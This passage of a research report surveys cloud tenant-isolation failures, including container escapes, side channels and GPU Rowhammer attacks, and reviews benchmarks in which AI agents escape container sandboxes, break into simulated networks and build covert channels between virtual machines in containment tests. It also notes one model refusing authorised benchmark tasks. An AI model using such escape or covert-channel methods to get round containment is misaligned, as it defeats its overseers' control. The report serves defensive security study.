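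Wiz says it reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest, 59 days before NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. The Zero Day Initiative (2025), which runs the contest, says NVIDIA received the report on 5 June, which would make the gap 40 days. Operators could install a new version or turn the helper off. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists no known exploitation as of 18 July, but that was only three days after the bulletin, again too early to mean much.

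### Azurescape and the old copy of runc

A container escape harms other customers only if the attacker can then reach their systems. In 2021, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Azure Container Instances, Microsoft's serverless container service. According to Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape*, the service was using a version of runc from October 2016. The researchers escaped their container through a runc flaw that had been publicly fixed in 2019, more than two years earlier.

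They were still inside a virtual machine that Microsoft had reserved for them, and they did not escape it. They tried to contact neighbouring machines but failed, probably because of a firewall. The cluster's Kubernetes software was years old, but they could not exploit one promising flaw because Microsoft had replaced the affected part with its own version and copied the fix into it.

The researchers reached other customers through an access token. When a customer asked to run a command in a container, a Microsoft management service sent the token to the machine running that container, even though the machine didn't need it. Anyone holding the token could run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that controlled the cluster. The cluster held about 100 customer workloads.

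Microsoft stopped sending the token and later closed a second route through the same service. Unit 42 gives no exact dates for the report or the fix, but says that Microsoft acted quickly and that it knows of no attacks.

*Azure Container Instances Escape* (GRoomPang, 2022) describes finding the same old version of runc on some of the service's machines in November 2021, after Azurescape had become public. The team reported it on 9 December, and Microsoft updated runc on 18 January 2022, almost three years after the fix for it was published. Microsoft had already closed the route between customers but not the escape from the container, and GRoomPang reached the host but no other customers.

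### ChaosDB and other notebook flaws

Azure Cosmos DB is a Microsoft database service that used to include a hosted notebook for exploring data. According to Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021), Microsoft turned the notebook on by default without making this clear to customers.

Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes how the company's researchers got from their own notebook to other customers' databases. Code in most of the notebook's languages ran as an ordinary user, but code in one ran as root, which gave the researchers full control of their own container. That should have been a minor problem, but Microsoft had put the firewall rules that blocked access to its internal network inside the container, where a customer with root access could remove them.

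Beyond the firewall, an internal service gave out certificates and private keys without properly checking who requested them. Microsoft may have assumed that only its own software could reach the service. The certificates were also far too powerful, giving access to the management system for more than 500 database accounts in one region and to the keys that controlled those accounts' data. One certificate also worked over the internet on more than 100 management panels in several regions, so an attacker could have kept access after losing the notebook.

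The researchers who found ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB, needed less than a week and used only 6 of the 25 secrets they obtained. They reported it on 12 August 2021, and two days later they saw that Microsoft had disabled the notebook feature. By 16 August, some of the stolen credentials had stopped working. The flaw had exposed several thousand customers. Microsoft told these customers it had no sign that anyone except the researchers had obtained their keys, according to Security Affairs' *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers*. Customers still had to take steps themselves to be fully protected.

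In 2022, Orca Security found a much narrower flaw, CosMiss, in Cosmos DB's notebooks. Microsoft's notebook service had stopped checking whether a request came from a logged-in user, so anyone who knew a session's random identifier could open its notebook. Orca says this also let an attacker run code in the notebook's container, but Microsoft (2022) says an attacker could only read and change notebooks, not execute them.

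Microsoft introduced the error on 12 August and fixed it on 6 October, two or three days after Orca's report, depending on whose dates are right. The company found no attempts to guess identifiers in its logs from that period. Guessing would almost certainly have failed because the identifier had 128 random bits and a session lasted at most an hour. An attacker making a billion guesses a second would have had about one chance in 10^26 of finding a particular session. Working faster or in parallel would not have made guessing practical, but the attacker could still have obtained a leaked identifier.

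### Replicate and Hugging Face

Both companies run AI models that customers upload. A model can contain ordinary program code, so accepting one often means running a stranger's program.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how its researchers found a way to reach other customers' data at Replicate without escaping to the host. Their container shared its network connection with another container, which was already logged in to a central queue over an unencrypted link. The queue held requests and results for many customers. The researchers could have read and altered any of them through that link, though they tested this only on a second account of their own. They disclosed the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it promptly. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised.

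Wiz found two separate routes between customers at Hugging Face. Through one, a model could obtain the identity of the machine it was running on and use it to reach secrets in a cluster shared by many customers. The researchers call this a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's Kubernetes service. They recommended a setting that keeps containers from obtaining the machine's identity.

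The second route was through Spaces, which hosts small AI applications. Wiz found that the running applications were well isolated but the system that built them was not. During a build, a customer's code could read and overwrite other customers' images in a shared store, so an attacker could have replaced someone else's application with a malicious copy. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal stores. In its account, Wiz gives no date for the report or the fixes and doesn't discuss whether anyone had exploited the flaws.

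### Recent cases

The most serious cross-customer flaw covered here from 2026 was also in Cosmos DB. Wiz found it with some help from its AI vulnerability researcher and described it in *CosmosEscape*. Microsoft ran customers' database queries on gateways that served many customers. The restrictions on those queries failed, so the researchers could use a query to run their own code on a gateway.

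The gateway could use a signing key to retrieve the main key, which works like a password, for any Cosmos DB account in any region. Microsoft's own databases for Teams and Copilot were among those potentially exposed. Databases that customers had isolated from the public network were exposed too, because the gateway enforced that isolation.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the way in within 48 hours. Microsoft also redesigned the system to remove the platform-wide key and finished rolling out the new design in July 2026. It found no sign in its logs that anyone but the researchers had used the flaw.

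Other services have had simpler failures. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026) describes a dashboard-sharing feature that let one customer steal another's private data. In Google's Vertex AI, an attacker could run code in another customer's model-serving system. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* traces this flaw to a predictable storage name and a missing ownership check. Google has since fixed it.

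### How attackers could reach other customers

The cases fall roughly into three groups: runtime flaws, misconfigurations (including missing checks), and overly broad credentials or management access. Several belong to more than one group, so for each case the table gives the failure that most affected what an attacker could reach.

| Case | Main failure | What an attacker could reach | From report to fix |
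|---|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2019-5736 | Runtime flaw | The host | At least 32 days |
| runc, CVE-2024-21626 | Runtime flaw | The host | 51 days |
| runc, November 2025 | Runtime flaws | The host | At least 20 days |
| NVIDIA, CVE-2024-0132 | Runtime flaw | The host, and at some providers a shared cluster | 25 days, with a second fix in 2025 |
| NVIDIA, CVE-2025-23266 | Runtime flaw | The host and every customer on it | 40 or 59 days |
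| Azurescape | Over-broad credential | Every customer in a cluster | Not published |
| ChaosDB | Over-broad credentials | Several thousand customers' databases | 2 days to disable the feature |
| CosMiss | Missing check | A notebook, if the attacker knew its identifier | 2 or 3 days |
| Replicate | Misconfiguration | All customers' prompts and results | Not published |
| Hugging Face models | Over-broad credential | Secrets in a shared cluster | Not published |
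| Hugging Face Spaces | Misconfiguration | Other customers' application images | Not published |
| CosmosEscape | Over-broad credential | Every Cosmos DB database | 2 days, then about 8 months for the full fix |

Over-broad credentials gave attackers the widest reach. The initial flaw was sometimes minor, as with the notebook language that ran as root. The damage then depended on which keys the attacker could find. Misconfigurations could also expose a whole platform if they affected something all customers used, such as Replicate's queue.

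What an attacker could reach through a runtime flaw depended on whether other customers were using the same host. Azure Container Instances kept customers on separate virtual machines. Azurescape got around that separation, but the separate machines were still useful because they forced the researchers to find a second failure. On shared GPU hosts, other customers were often present, and an escape alone could be enough to reach their data. Wiz says it used similar escapes to access sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

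### What the published cases leave out

Researchers who search for a flaw and find nothing rarely publish, and nobody knows how many hours they spend, so the published cases can't be used to estimate a rate of flaws per service or per year. Microsoft appears often, but this could reflect how much researchers look at Azure or how well Microsoft pays them (it paid $40,000 for ChaosDB).

The public record may understate credential problems more than other types of flaw. A provider that finds a key that grants too much access in its own systems can replace it without telling anyone, while the makers of runc and the NVIDIA toolkit have to announce a serious flaw because thousands of operators must install the fix.

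None of these cases was a flaw in a hypervisor or in the Linux kernel itself. This isn't evidence that either is sound, since the researchers were mostly examining container software and managed services. Evidence about exploitation is also weak. A provider can check its own service's logs, but runc's maintainers can't see what happens on other people's machines.

### Assumptions 1, 2 and 4

The assumption that escape flaws are rare and hard to find looks doubtful for container runtimes and GPU tools. Two of the November 2025 flaws were in every known version of runc, so they had gone unnoticed despite the attention that followed the escapes of 2019 and 2024. Such flaws may have seemed rare mainly because few people were looking for them.

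Finding one flaw also made others easier to find. Li Fubang built on Lei Wang's findings to discover a second way to exploit one of the 2025 flaws, and Sarai found a version of the 2019 flaw in LXC. A persistent agent could do this follow-up work across many programs. After the 2025 reports, however, runc's maintainers checked every place where runc writes data and found no more dangerous ones. A program may have only a limited number of flaws of one type, and defenders can search for them too.

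In the public record, the runc and NVIDIA flaws were fixed before any known exploitation, but the fixes often took far too long to reach the machines that needed them. Azure's old runc is the clearest example. *'Leaky Vessels' Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments* (Nisimi, 2024) reported vulnerable copies of runc in 60% of cloud environments almost three months after the January 2024 fix. The figure comes from Orca, which sells cloud security, and doesn't show how many of those environments ran strangers' images. That matters because companies that run only images they trust are in much less danger.

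In 2019, someone published working attack code within two days. A fix made within Modal's 24-hour deadline for critical flaws would have come before that code, but perhaps not before an attack by a fast agent. Advance notice helps vendors respond quickly, as it did in 2024 when Amazon and Google released same-day updates, but only if the person who finds the flaw reports it.

The cases most clearly contradict the assumption that tenants can't reach shared services, stored credentials or the control plane. Researchers reached shared services or credentials from ordinary customer accounts at Microsoft, Replicate and Hugging Face. Much of the work was exploring a system and checking what each credential gave access to.

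Providers closed some of these routes within days, because they could change their own service without waiting for customers to install anything. Removing the underlying problem can take longer. Microsoft needed about eight months after the CosmosEscape report to finish its redesign. Until then, it had to rely more on keeping attackers off the gateways, because any new way in might have led to the same key.

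## Experiments on leaks through shared hardware

The publicly documented attacks relied on mistakes in software or in a provider's settings. A side channel can work without such mistakes because information leaks through hardware that two tenants share. Assumption 3 is that these leaks are too slow or uncertain to be worth pursuing. Researchers have been testing this assumption since 2009, sometimes in commercial clouds, using their own accounts as the victims.

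### What a side channel needs

A side-channel attack usually starts with co-location, where the attacker's workload runs on the same physical machine as the victim's. The two workloads must also share a component whose state depends on what each of them does. A common example is a *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The attacker then needs a measurable signal, such as a slight delay when the victim has been using the cache. Finally, the attacker must interpret that signal despite noise from every other tenant on the machine.

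An attack fails if any of these is missing, so defenders have several ways to stop one. A provider can keep unrelated customers on separate machines or stop them from sharing a component. Operating system developers can make measurements less precise, and a programmer can write code that behaves the same way whatever the secret is.

Shared hardware causes two other problems. A component may still hold one customer's data when the next customer starts using it, and if the next customer is an attacker, they can read that data. In some memory chips, repeatedly accessing one row of cells can change bits stored in the rows beside it. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, lets an attacker alter data, which a side channel can't do.

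### Getting onto the victim's machine

Ristenpart and colleagues (2009) began this line of research on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. They studied how Amazon assigned virtual machines to physical hosts and developed ways to get their own onto the same host as a target, as *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) recounts. With a few dollars' worth of virtual machines, they had about a 40% chance of sharing a host with the target.

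Clouds are much larger now, and serverless platforms give customers little say over where their code runs, but they also make it easy to try again. *Kumo* (2026) uses a simulator for serverless security to model an attacker that can't see where the platform places a job but can raise the odds of co-location by sending more requests. An earlier paper by Zhao's team showed that an attacker could get containers onto the same hosts as a chosen victim's containers on Google Cloud Run.

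Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, did something similar on Azure Functions, Microsoft's serverless service. Using ordinary accounts and no inside knowledge of how Microsoft assigns work to machines, they got functions from different accounts onto the same machine in all five attempts, for less than $25 in total. They did not extract any data.

Random placement would be harder to exploit, but regular placement lets providers send a customer's next request to a machine that already holds the program, which avoids a slow start. Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler that partly separates users while keeping some of this benefit. Renting a dedicated host solves the problem more completely, but the cheapest ones at Amazon and Microsoft cost $323 and $444 a month, more than ten times as much as running the same work on a serverless platform.

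### A cache leak on Google Cloud Run

An attacker on the same machine as its victim still has to extract useful information. In describing EC2's security design, Amazon ruled out one well-known type of cache attack as impractical. Zhao and colleagues tested that claim on Google Cloud Run, where most machines used Intel server processors.

The victim was a container run by the researchers that produced digital signatures using a deprecated version of the OpenSSL library. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and someone who learns enough bits of these numbers across several signatures can work out the permanent signing key. The attacker could send the victim requests, as any user of a web service can, and knew how the library was laid out in memory, which is a realistic assumption because anyone can download the software.

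The researchers tried the attack on 52 pairs of co-located containers and picked up a signal in 47. In those 47, they recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits, and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time needed for co-location.

Before this work, existing methods could reasonably be called too slow. Noise from other tenants made them take 10 to 24 times as long on Cloud Run as on a quiet machine. One preparatory step, in its most demanding form, would have taken at least 14.6 hours, while a serverless workload may stay on one host for only a few minutes. The researchers' new methods cut that step to 2.4 minutes, although neither the processors nor Google's isolation had become weaker.

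The result still depends on flaws in the victim's code. The team chose this version of OpenSSL because its memory use was known to reveal the secret, and better code would not have leaked it in this way. The attack also worked better because the researchers knew which part of the cache to search. When they searched the whole cache instead, they found the signal in 74% of attempts rather than 94%, and successful searches took about three minutes rather than six seconds.

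Updating the library fixes this leak, but the customer has to do it. Dividing the cache between tenants would be a more general fix, but Zhao and colleagues say that this often requires complex hardware and slows programs down. They say that randomising how programs use the cache is faster but gives no comprehensive guarantee of security.

### A leak across the virtual-machine boundary

Virtual machines on one host share its processor, which saves time by guessing which instructions a program will run next. Spectre attacks exploit the traces that wrong guesses leave. Processor makers responded partly by separating the records that the guesses rely on, so that one program can't influence the guesses made for another. Researchers at ETH Zurich found this separation incomplete between a virtual machine and its host, according to their paper's abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre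 Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*.

The VMScape attack starts inside a virtual machine that the attacker controls. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack works on all AMD Zen processors and on older Intel processors. OODA Loop's *VMScape* describes a proof of concept against KVM and QEMU, widely used Linux software for running virtual machines. The researchers read the host's memory at 32 bytes a second and obtained disk encryption keys in about 18 minutes.

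At that rate, copying a gigabyte would take about a year, so the leak is too slow for stealing a customer's database. But it is fast enough for stealing the database's encryption key, which can be as short as 32 bytes. Since a key that short takes little time to copy, most of the 18 minutes presumably went on finding it.

Linux distributions released patches that clear the processor's records when control passes from a virtual machine back to the host. Intel said in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that its existing protections could deal with the problem and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. But new variants keep appearing. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one from the research group VUSec that targets browsers, language runtimes and the operating-system kernel.

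### Leaks between GPU users

LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, is a vulnerability in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast working memory when a program finished, so the next program could read the data left there. On an AMD card, the researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find the problem on NVIDIA's cards, which most GPU clouds use. The makers fixed some products, and AMD announced an optional mode that would clear the memory. The case matters for platforms that give each customer a whole card in turn, because this protects a customer's data only if the card's memory is cleared before the next customer uses it.

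Linked GPUs can leak information while both are in use. In *NVBleed*, Zhang and Marquez (2025) studied NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. Within a single virtual machine, they could tell which of 18 applications was running. On Google Cloud, they found that the leak also crossed between virtual machines, and they used it to identify 3D characters in Blender, a graphics program. They scored above 88% on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications.

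They also built a *covert channel*, in which two programs cooperate to pass data along a route not meant for communication. It carried more than 70 kilobits a second between two GPUs, over 250 times VMScape's rate, with an error rate of 4.78%. Cooperation makes leaking data much easier, because the sender can produce a clear signal and the receiver can be set up to detect it.

Hardware partitions within a card are meant to prevent such interference, but researchers have found weaknesses in them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite two other studies of Multi-Instance GPU, which partitions a card this way. A 2023 study examined the records a card uses to look up memory addresses, and a 2026 study attacked the partitioned cache. NVIDIA dismissed Nazaraliyev and colleagues' own findings as coarse-grained, and it may be right that a coarse leak won't reveal a model's contents. But NVBleed's results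 suggest that a fairly coarse signal can show what a neighbour is running, which some customers would want to keep private.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computer memory are more than a decade old. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended them to an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. This was difficult partly because NVIDIA doesn't publish how its cards arrange data in memory. The attack could change only about 16 bits per gigabyte. But changing a single bit cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

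NVIDIA's main recommendation was to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the card can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. Error correction stopped the attacks known at the time.

In 2026, researchers moved from damaging data to taking over machines. The attack in *GPUBreach* (2026) altered the tables that control which parts of memory a GPU program can use, then used that access to take control of the host. It worked even with the IOMMU, the hardware that limits a device's memory access, turned on. Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with it turned off. Tom's Hardware reports that GDDRHammer could give an attacker full control of the host, but heise's article *GPUBreach* reports that it could not.

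The GPUBreach team reported its findings to NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA said it might update its security advice. Google offered a $600 reward, which heise takes as a sign that the company doesn't consider the danger great, since it sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later defeated error correction as well. With error correction off, it changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. With so many errors, some fell close enough together to get past the correction when it was on. Three of the four cards were in a cloud whose provider didn't let customers turn on error correction, the recommended defence.

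The team tested error correction on its own A6000. About once an hour, the attack caused an error that the card could detect but not repair, which stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The team estimates that this attack would put a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card met NVIDIA's criteria for a defective product. The researchers also gained administrator rights on the host. Preparation took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

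That last test assumed a card with only one user, so it didn't show one tenant attacking another on the same card. The result could still matter to customers who have a card to themselves but share the host, as Runpod's customers can. Passthrough, which keeps the driver inside the tenant's own virtual machine, would probably contain the damage.

So far, Lin and colleagues have not been able to change any bits on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA uses in many of its data-centre GPUs, or on some newer workstation cards. They reported their findings to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Stronger error correction would help, but the existing kind already takes up 6.25% of a card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors,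 although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

| Study | Hardware and setting | Starting access | Measured result | Fix or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Intel server processors, Google Cloud Run | A container on the victim's machine | Median of 81% of a secret number, in 19 seconds | Newer cryptographic code |
| Shao and colleagues | Azure Functions | Ordinary accounts | Co-location in 5 of 5 attempts | Less predictable placement |
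| VMScape | AMD Zen and older Intel processors, laboratory | A virtual machine | 32 bytes a second | Linux patches |
| LeftoverLocals | GPUs from four makers, laboratory | A program on the same GPU | A language model's answers | Clearing memory between programs |
| Zhang and Marquez | Linked NVIDIA GPUs, partly on Google Cloud | A program on a linked GPU | Over 70 kilobits a second between cooperating programs | Not sharing linked cards |
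| *GPUBreach* | NVIDIA A6000, laboratory | An ordinary GPU program | Control of the host | Error correction, until GPUThor |
| Lin and colleagues | Four NVIDIA workstation cards, three of them in a cloud | An ordinary GPU program | Control of the host despite error correction | Other memory types; stronger correction |

### AI systems and side channels

AI systems can already do parts of this work. There seems to be no published case of an AI agent using a side channel to steal data from another customer in a commercial cloud, though such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

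In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write working versions of two well-known processor attacks. Without help, the best model succeeded at one attack in 2 runs out of 10, and no model succeeded at the other. The researchers then supplied reference notes, some of which an expert had to correct, and a second agent that checked the results on the machine itself. Success rates rose to between 60% and 90%. An attempt cost $1.15 to $3.01 and took roughly four to seven minutes.

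The researchers tested known attacks on their own machines and specified the victim program. A run of the cache attack counted as successful if it detected the victim's activity, even if it recovered no secret. In one part of the study, a single agent without notes failed every time and often attributed problems caused by its own mistakes to background noise or the processor's protections. But the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably need less help.

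In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to look for new leaks. Their system read documentation for iOS, Apple's phone software, proposed possible leaks and tested them on real phones. It found 39 previously unreported ways for an ordinary app to measure what else the phone was doing. Using these and known leaks, an app could identify which of 100 websites a user was visiting with 96.7% accuracy. The team told Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still investigating when they wrote the paper. The study covered leaks through the operating system and left out attacks that measure the processor directly, so its results may not apply to cloud hardware.

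The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) argues that agents reduce the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. Its main example relies on analysing physical signals from a device, which a cloud tenant could rarely measure.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own containment, which *Securing our frontier model training environment* described in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in those tests passed data between separate virtual machines through shared hardware after being asked to do so. Because the agents were cooperating, this was a covert channel, which is much easier to achieve than spying on a customer who isn't cooperating. But an attacker who runs many agents in parallel may control both ends of such a channel. Blocking outbound access would then be less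 effective, because a blocked agent could pass data to another agent that had a connection.

### What automation could make cheaper

Much of the work in these experiments is repetitive. An attacker has to launch workloads until one runs on the same machine as the target, measure how each new machine behaves, and try again when the signal disappears. An agent could do all of this for little more than the cost of the computing. On Azure Functions, that cost was already less than $5 per co-location, so placement may no longer be the main obstacle on similar platforms.

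Adapting an attack to different hardware has been expensive because it required a specialist. In the uGen study, a timing value that worked on one family of processors was almost ten times too high for another, and the agents corrected it by testing on the machine. Using several generations of hardware would therefore protect a cloud less against an agent than against a person with one carefully tuned program.

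Interpreting noisy data should also take less effort, although researchers were using machine learning for this well before AI agents. Zhao and colleagues collected more than 120,000 recordings to train and validate one of their classifiers. Xu and colleagues used a general-purpose model that needed only a few examples of each activity, which removes much of the work of collecting data for each new target.

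Automation can't help an attacker whom the provider never places on the same hardware as the victim, or one who relies on sharing that no longer exists. Some early cloud attacks stopped working when providers turned off a feature that kept a single copy of identical data from different tenants. Providers also generally prevent different tenants from using the same processor core at the same time, which rules out another group of attacks.

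The hardware limits how fast each leak can run, and using more agents on more machines adds leaks without making any of them faster. But published rates may be far below the physical limit. Zhao and colleagues sped up one step by a factor of more than 300, and the number of bits that researchers could change on an NVIDIA card rose by a factor of thousands in little more than a year. People made these improvements by finding better methods. If agents can do similar research, a provider can't treat today's measured rate as a safe upper limit.

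Assumption 3 is therefore reasonable for large amounts of data but weak for small, valuable secrets. It is weakest on platforms where co-location is cheap and customers keep long-lived keys in memory. It also fits Rowhammer poorly, because attackers may be willing to wait four days for an uncertain attack that could give them control of the host.

### Why an agent might not bother

A capable agent will often have easier options than a side channel. The ChaosDB researchers found credentials that could get them into thousands of customers' databases. A side channel would have given them fragments of one customer's data, and only if they had been on the same hardware as a customer worth attacking.

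Software flaws are also getting cheaper to find. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that an automated system found and validated 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. One such flaw might expose every container on a host. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that an AI model escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times, each time through software flaws. *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to agents with too much access and to weakly isolated test systems.

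This is a strong argument about where an attacker would start, but it depends on the easier routes staying open. OpenAI's system also wrote patches for the flaws it found, and a provider can replace a key that has too many permissions within a day, while replacing processors and memory chips takes years. Side-channel attacks also leave less evidence than the use of a stolen credential, because the attacker doesn't have to log in to anything or send data to the victim over the network. Customers who have already dealt with the easier attacks have the most reason to worry about side channels. An example is a company that patches quickly and limits its permissions but still signs its software on a shared machine.

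## Controlled tests of AI agents against sandboxes and networks

Researchers can test the easier routes by giving an AI agent a sandbox or a network to break into and counting how often it succeeds. AI developers have also used their models to search for flaws in the software that keeps tenants apart. Most of this work dates from 2026, and some of the results were out of date within two months.

### SandboxEscapeBench

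*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 container escapes. Nearly all the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They published the first version in March.

The agent starts at a command line inside a container that runs in a virtual machine. The researchers put a short string of text in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that submits the string has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine, so the escape doesn't endanger the institute's own systems.

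The researchers tell the agent to get out of a container, but not which weakness they have put there. In most scenarios it has administrator rights inside the container. It can connect to the internet but has no search tool. It has no time limit, only a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Nobody is watching for intrusions, so the agent doesn't need to hide its activity. An attacker who rents an account starts in a similar position, but can't be sure that a weakness exists.

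Four of the scenarios involve Kubernetes weaknesses, such as an account with more permissions than it needs. Eight involve the container's settings or the runtime that starts it, including the runc flaws from 2019 and 2024. Six involve the host's kernel. All the weaknesses were already public. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, based mainly on how long a security professional would need, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings.

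| Level | Scenarios | Class of weakness | Estimated time for a professional | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious misconfigurations | Under 10 minutes | Nearly always escaped |
| 2 | 3 | Excessive permissions, or too much access to the host's processes | 10 to 30 minutes | Nearly always escaped |
| 3 | 7 | Dangerous permissions; known runtime and kernel flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
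| 4 | 2 | Known Kubernetes flaws that take several steps | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | Known runtime and kernel flaws that take expert knowledge | 1 to 2 hours | 0% |

The first version covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with five attempts at each scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, which implies that they rarely failed at the two easiest levels. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

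GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of its attempts. In 92% of its failed attempts, it stopped before its tokens ran out, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Nearly half of GPT-5.2's attempts contained language that resembled a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Its low score may therefore reflect reluctance as much as inability, and an attacker would not necessarily use a reluctant model.

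Marchand and colleagues also told two models which weakness they faced. Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on the hard scenarios and used far fewer tokens. GPT-5 benefited only when its token budget was small. So for Opus 4.5, at least, much of the difficulty was in finding the weakness rather than using it.

While building the benchmark, the team discovered four unplanned escape routes. In two, a model got into the virtual machine with default login details the team had left in place. In the other two, a model used an easier kernel flaw than the intended one. The team closed all four. Security specialists had set up these machines and still left working credentials within a tenant's reach, so assumption 4 failed.

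### More computation and newer models

Across all the scenarios together, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Individual scenarios didn't always follow this pattern, so a model's failure with a small token budget doesn't show that it can't escape. Many attempts cost about $1, and at that price five attempts at each of the 18 scenarios would cost about $90.

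The team had to revise the paper within two months. They tested several newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario, including those at levels 4 and 5, at least once in five attempts.

The revised paper compares this 100% with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier. It gives 49% elsewhere and doesn't explain the difference. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the lower figure counts individual attempts and the higher one counts scenarios solved at least once. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, so it succeeded in about 84% of attempts if it made all 90. It also had a much larger token budget than Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 had the same larger budget and failed 31 times, so the extra tokens can't account for the whole improvement.

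In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, its own attack crashed the sandbox. The other new models also failed many attempts this way. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. On a shared container host, a kernel crash would also interrupt every other tenant. The provider would probably notice quickly, but only after its customers had been affected.

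The benchmark provides little evidence about GPU services because none of its 18 scenarios involves a GPU driver. It tests ordinary containers with a deliberately added weakness, although a vendor has since rerun it on stronger isolation. Its main lesson for providers is that AI agents can now cheaply exploit a known weakness on a plain container host. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that operators should treat hypervisor separation as the minimum.

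### Simulated company networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks, or *cyber ranges*, to test what an agent can do after it gets onto one machine. These tests depend heavily on lateral movement. The ranges don't include the boundaries between a cloud's tenants, but an attacker who has escaped a container may need the same skills to reach a control plane.

An early range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. Yellow reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but gentic.news reports 2 of 10.

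AISI planted a route for the agent to find in those older ranges, but Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, has none. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had been through a security review and whose designers had considered how an attacker might approach it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12.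 But the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be explained by luck.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. In response, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

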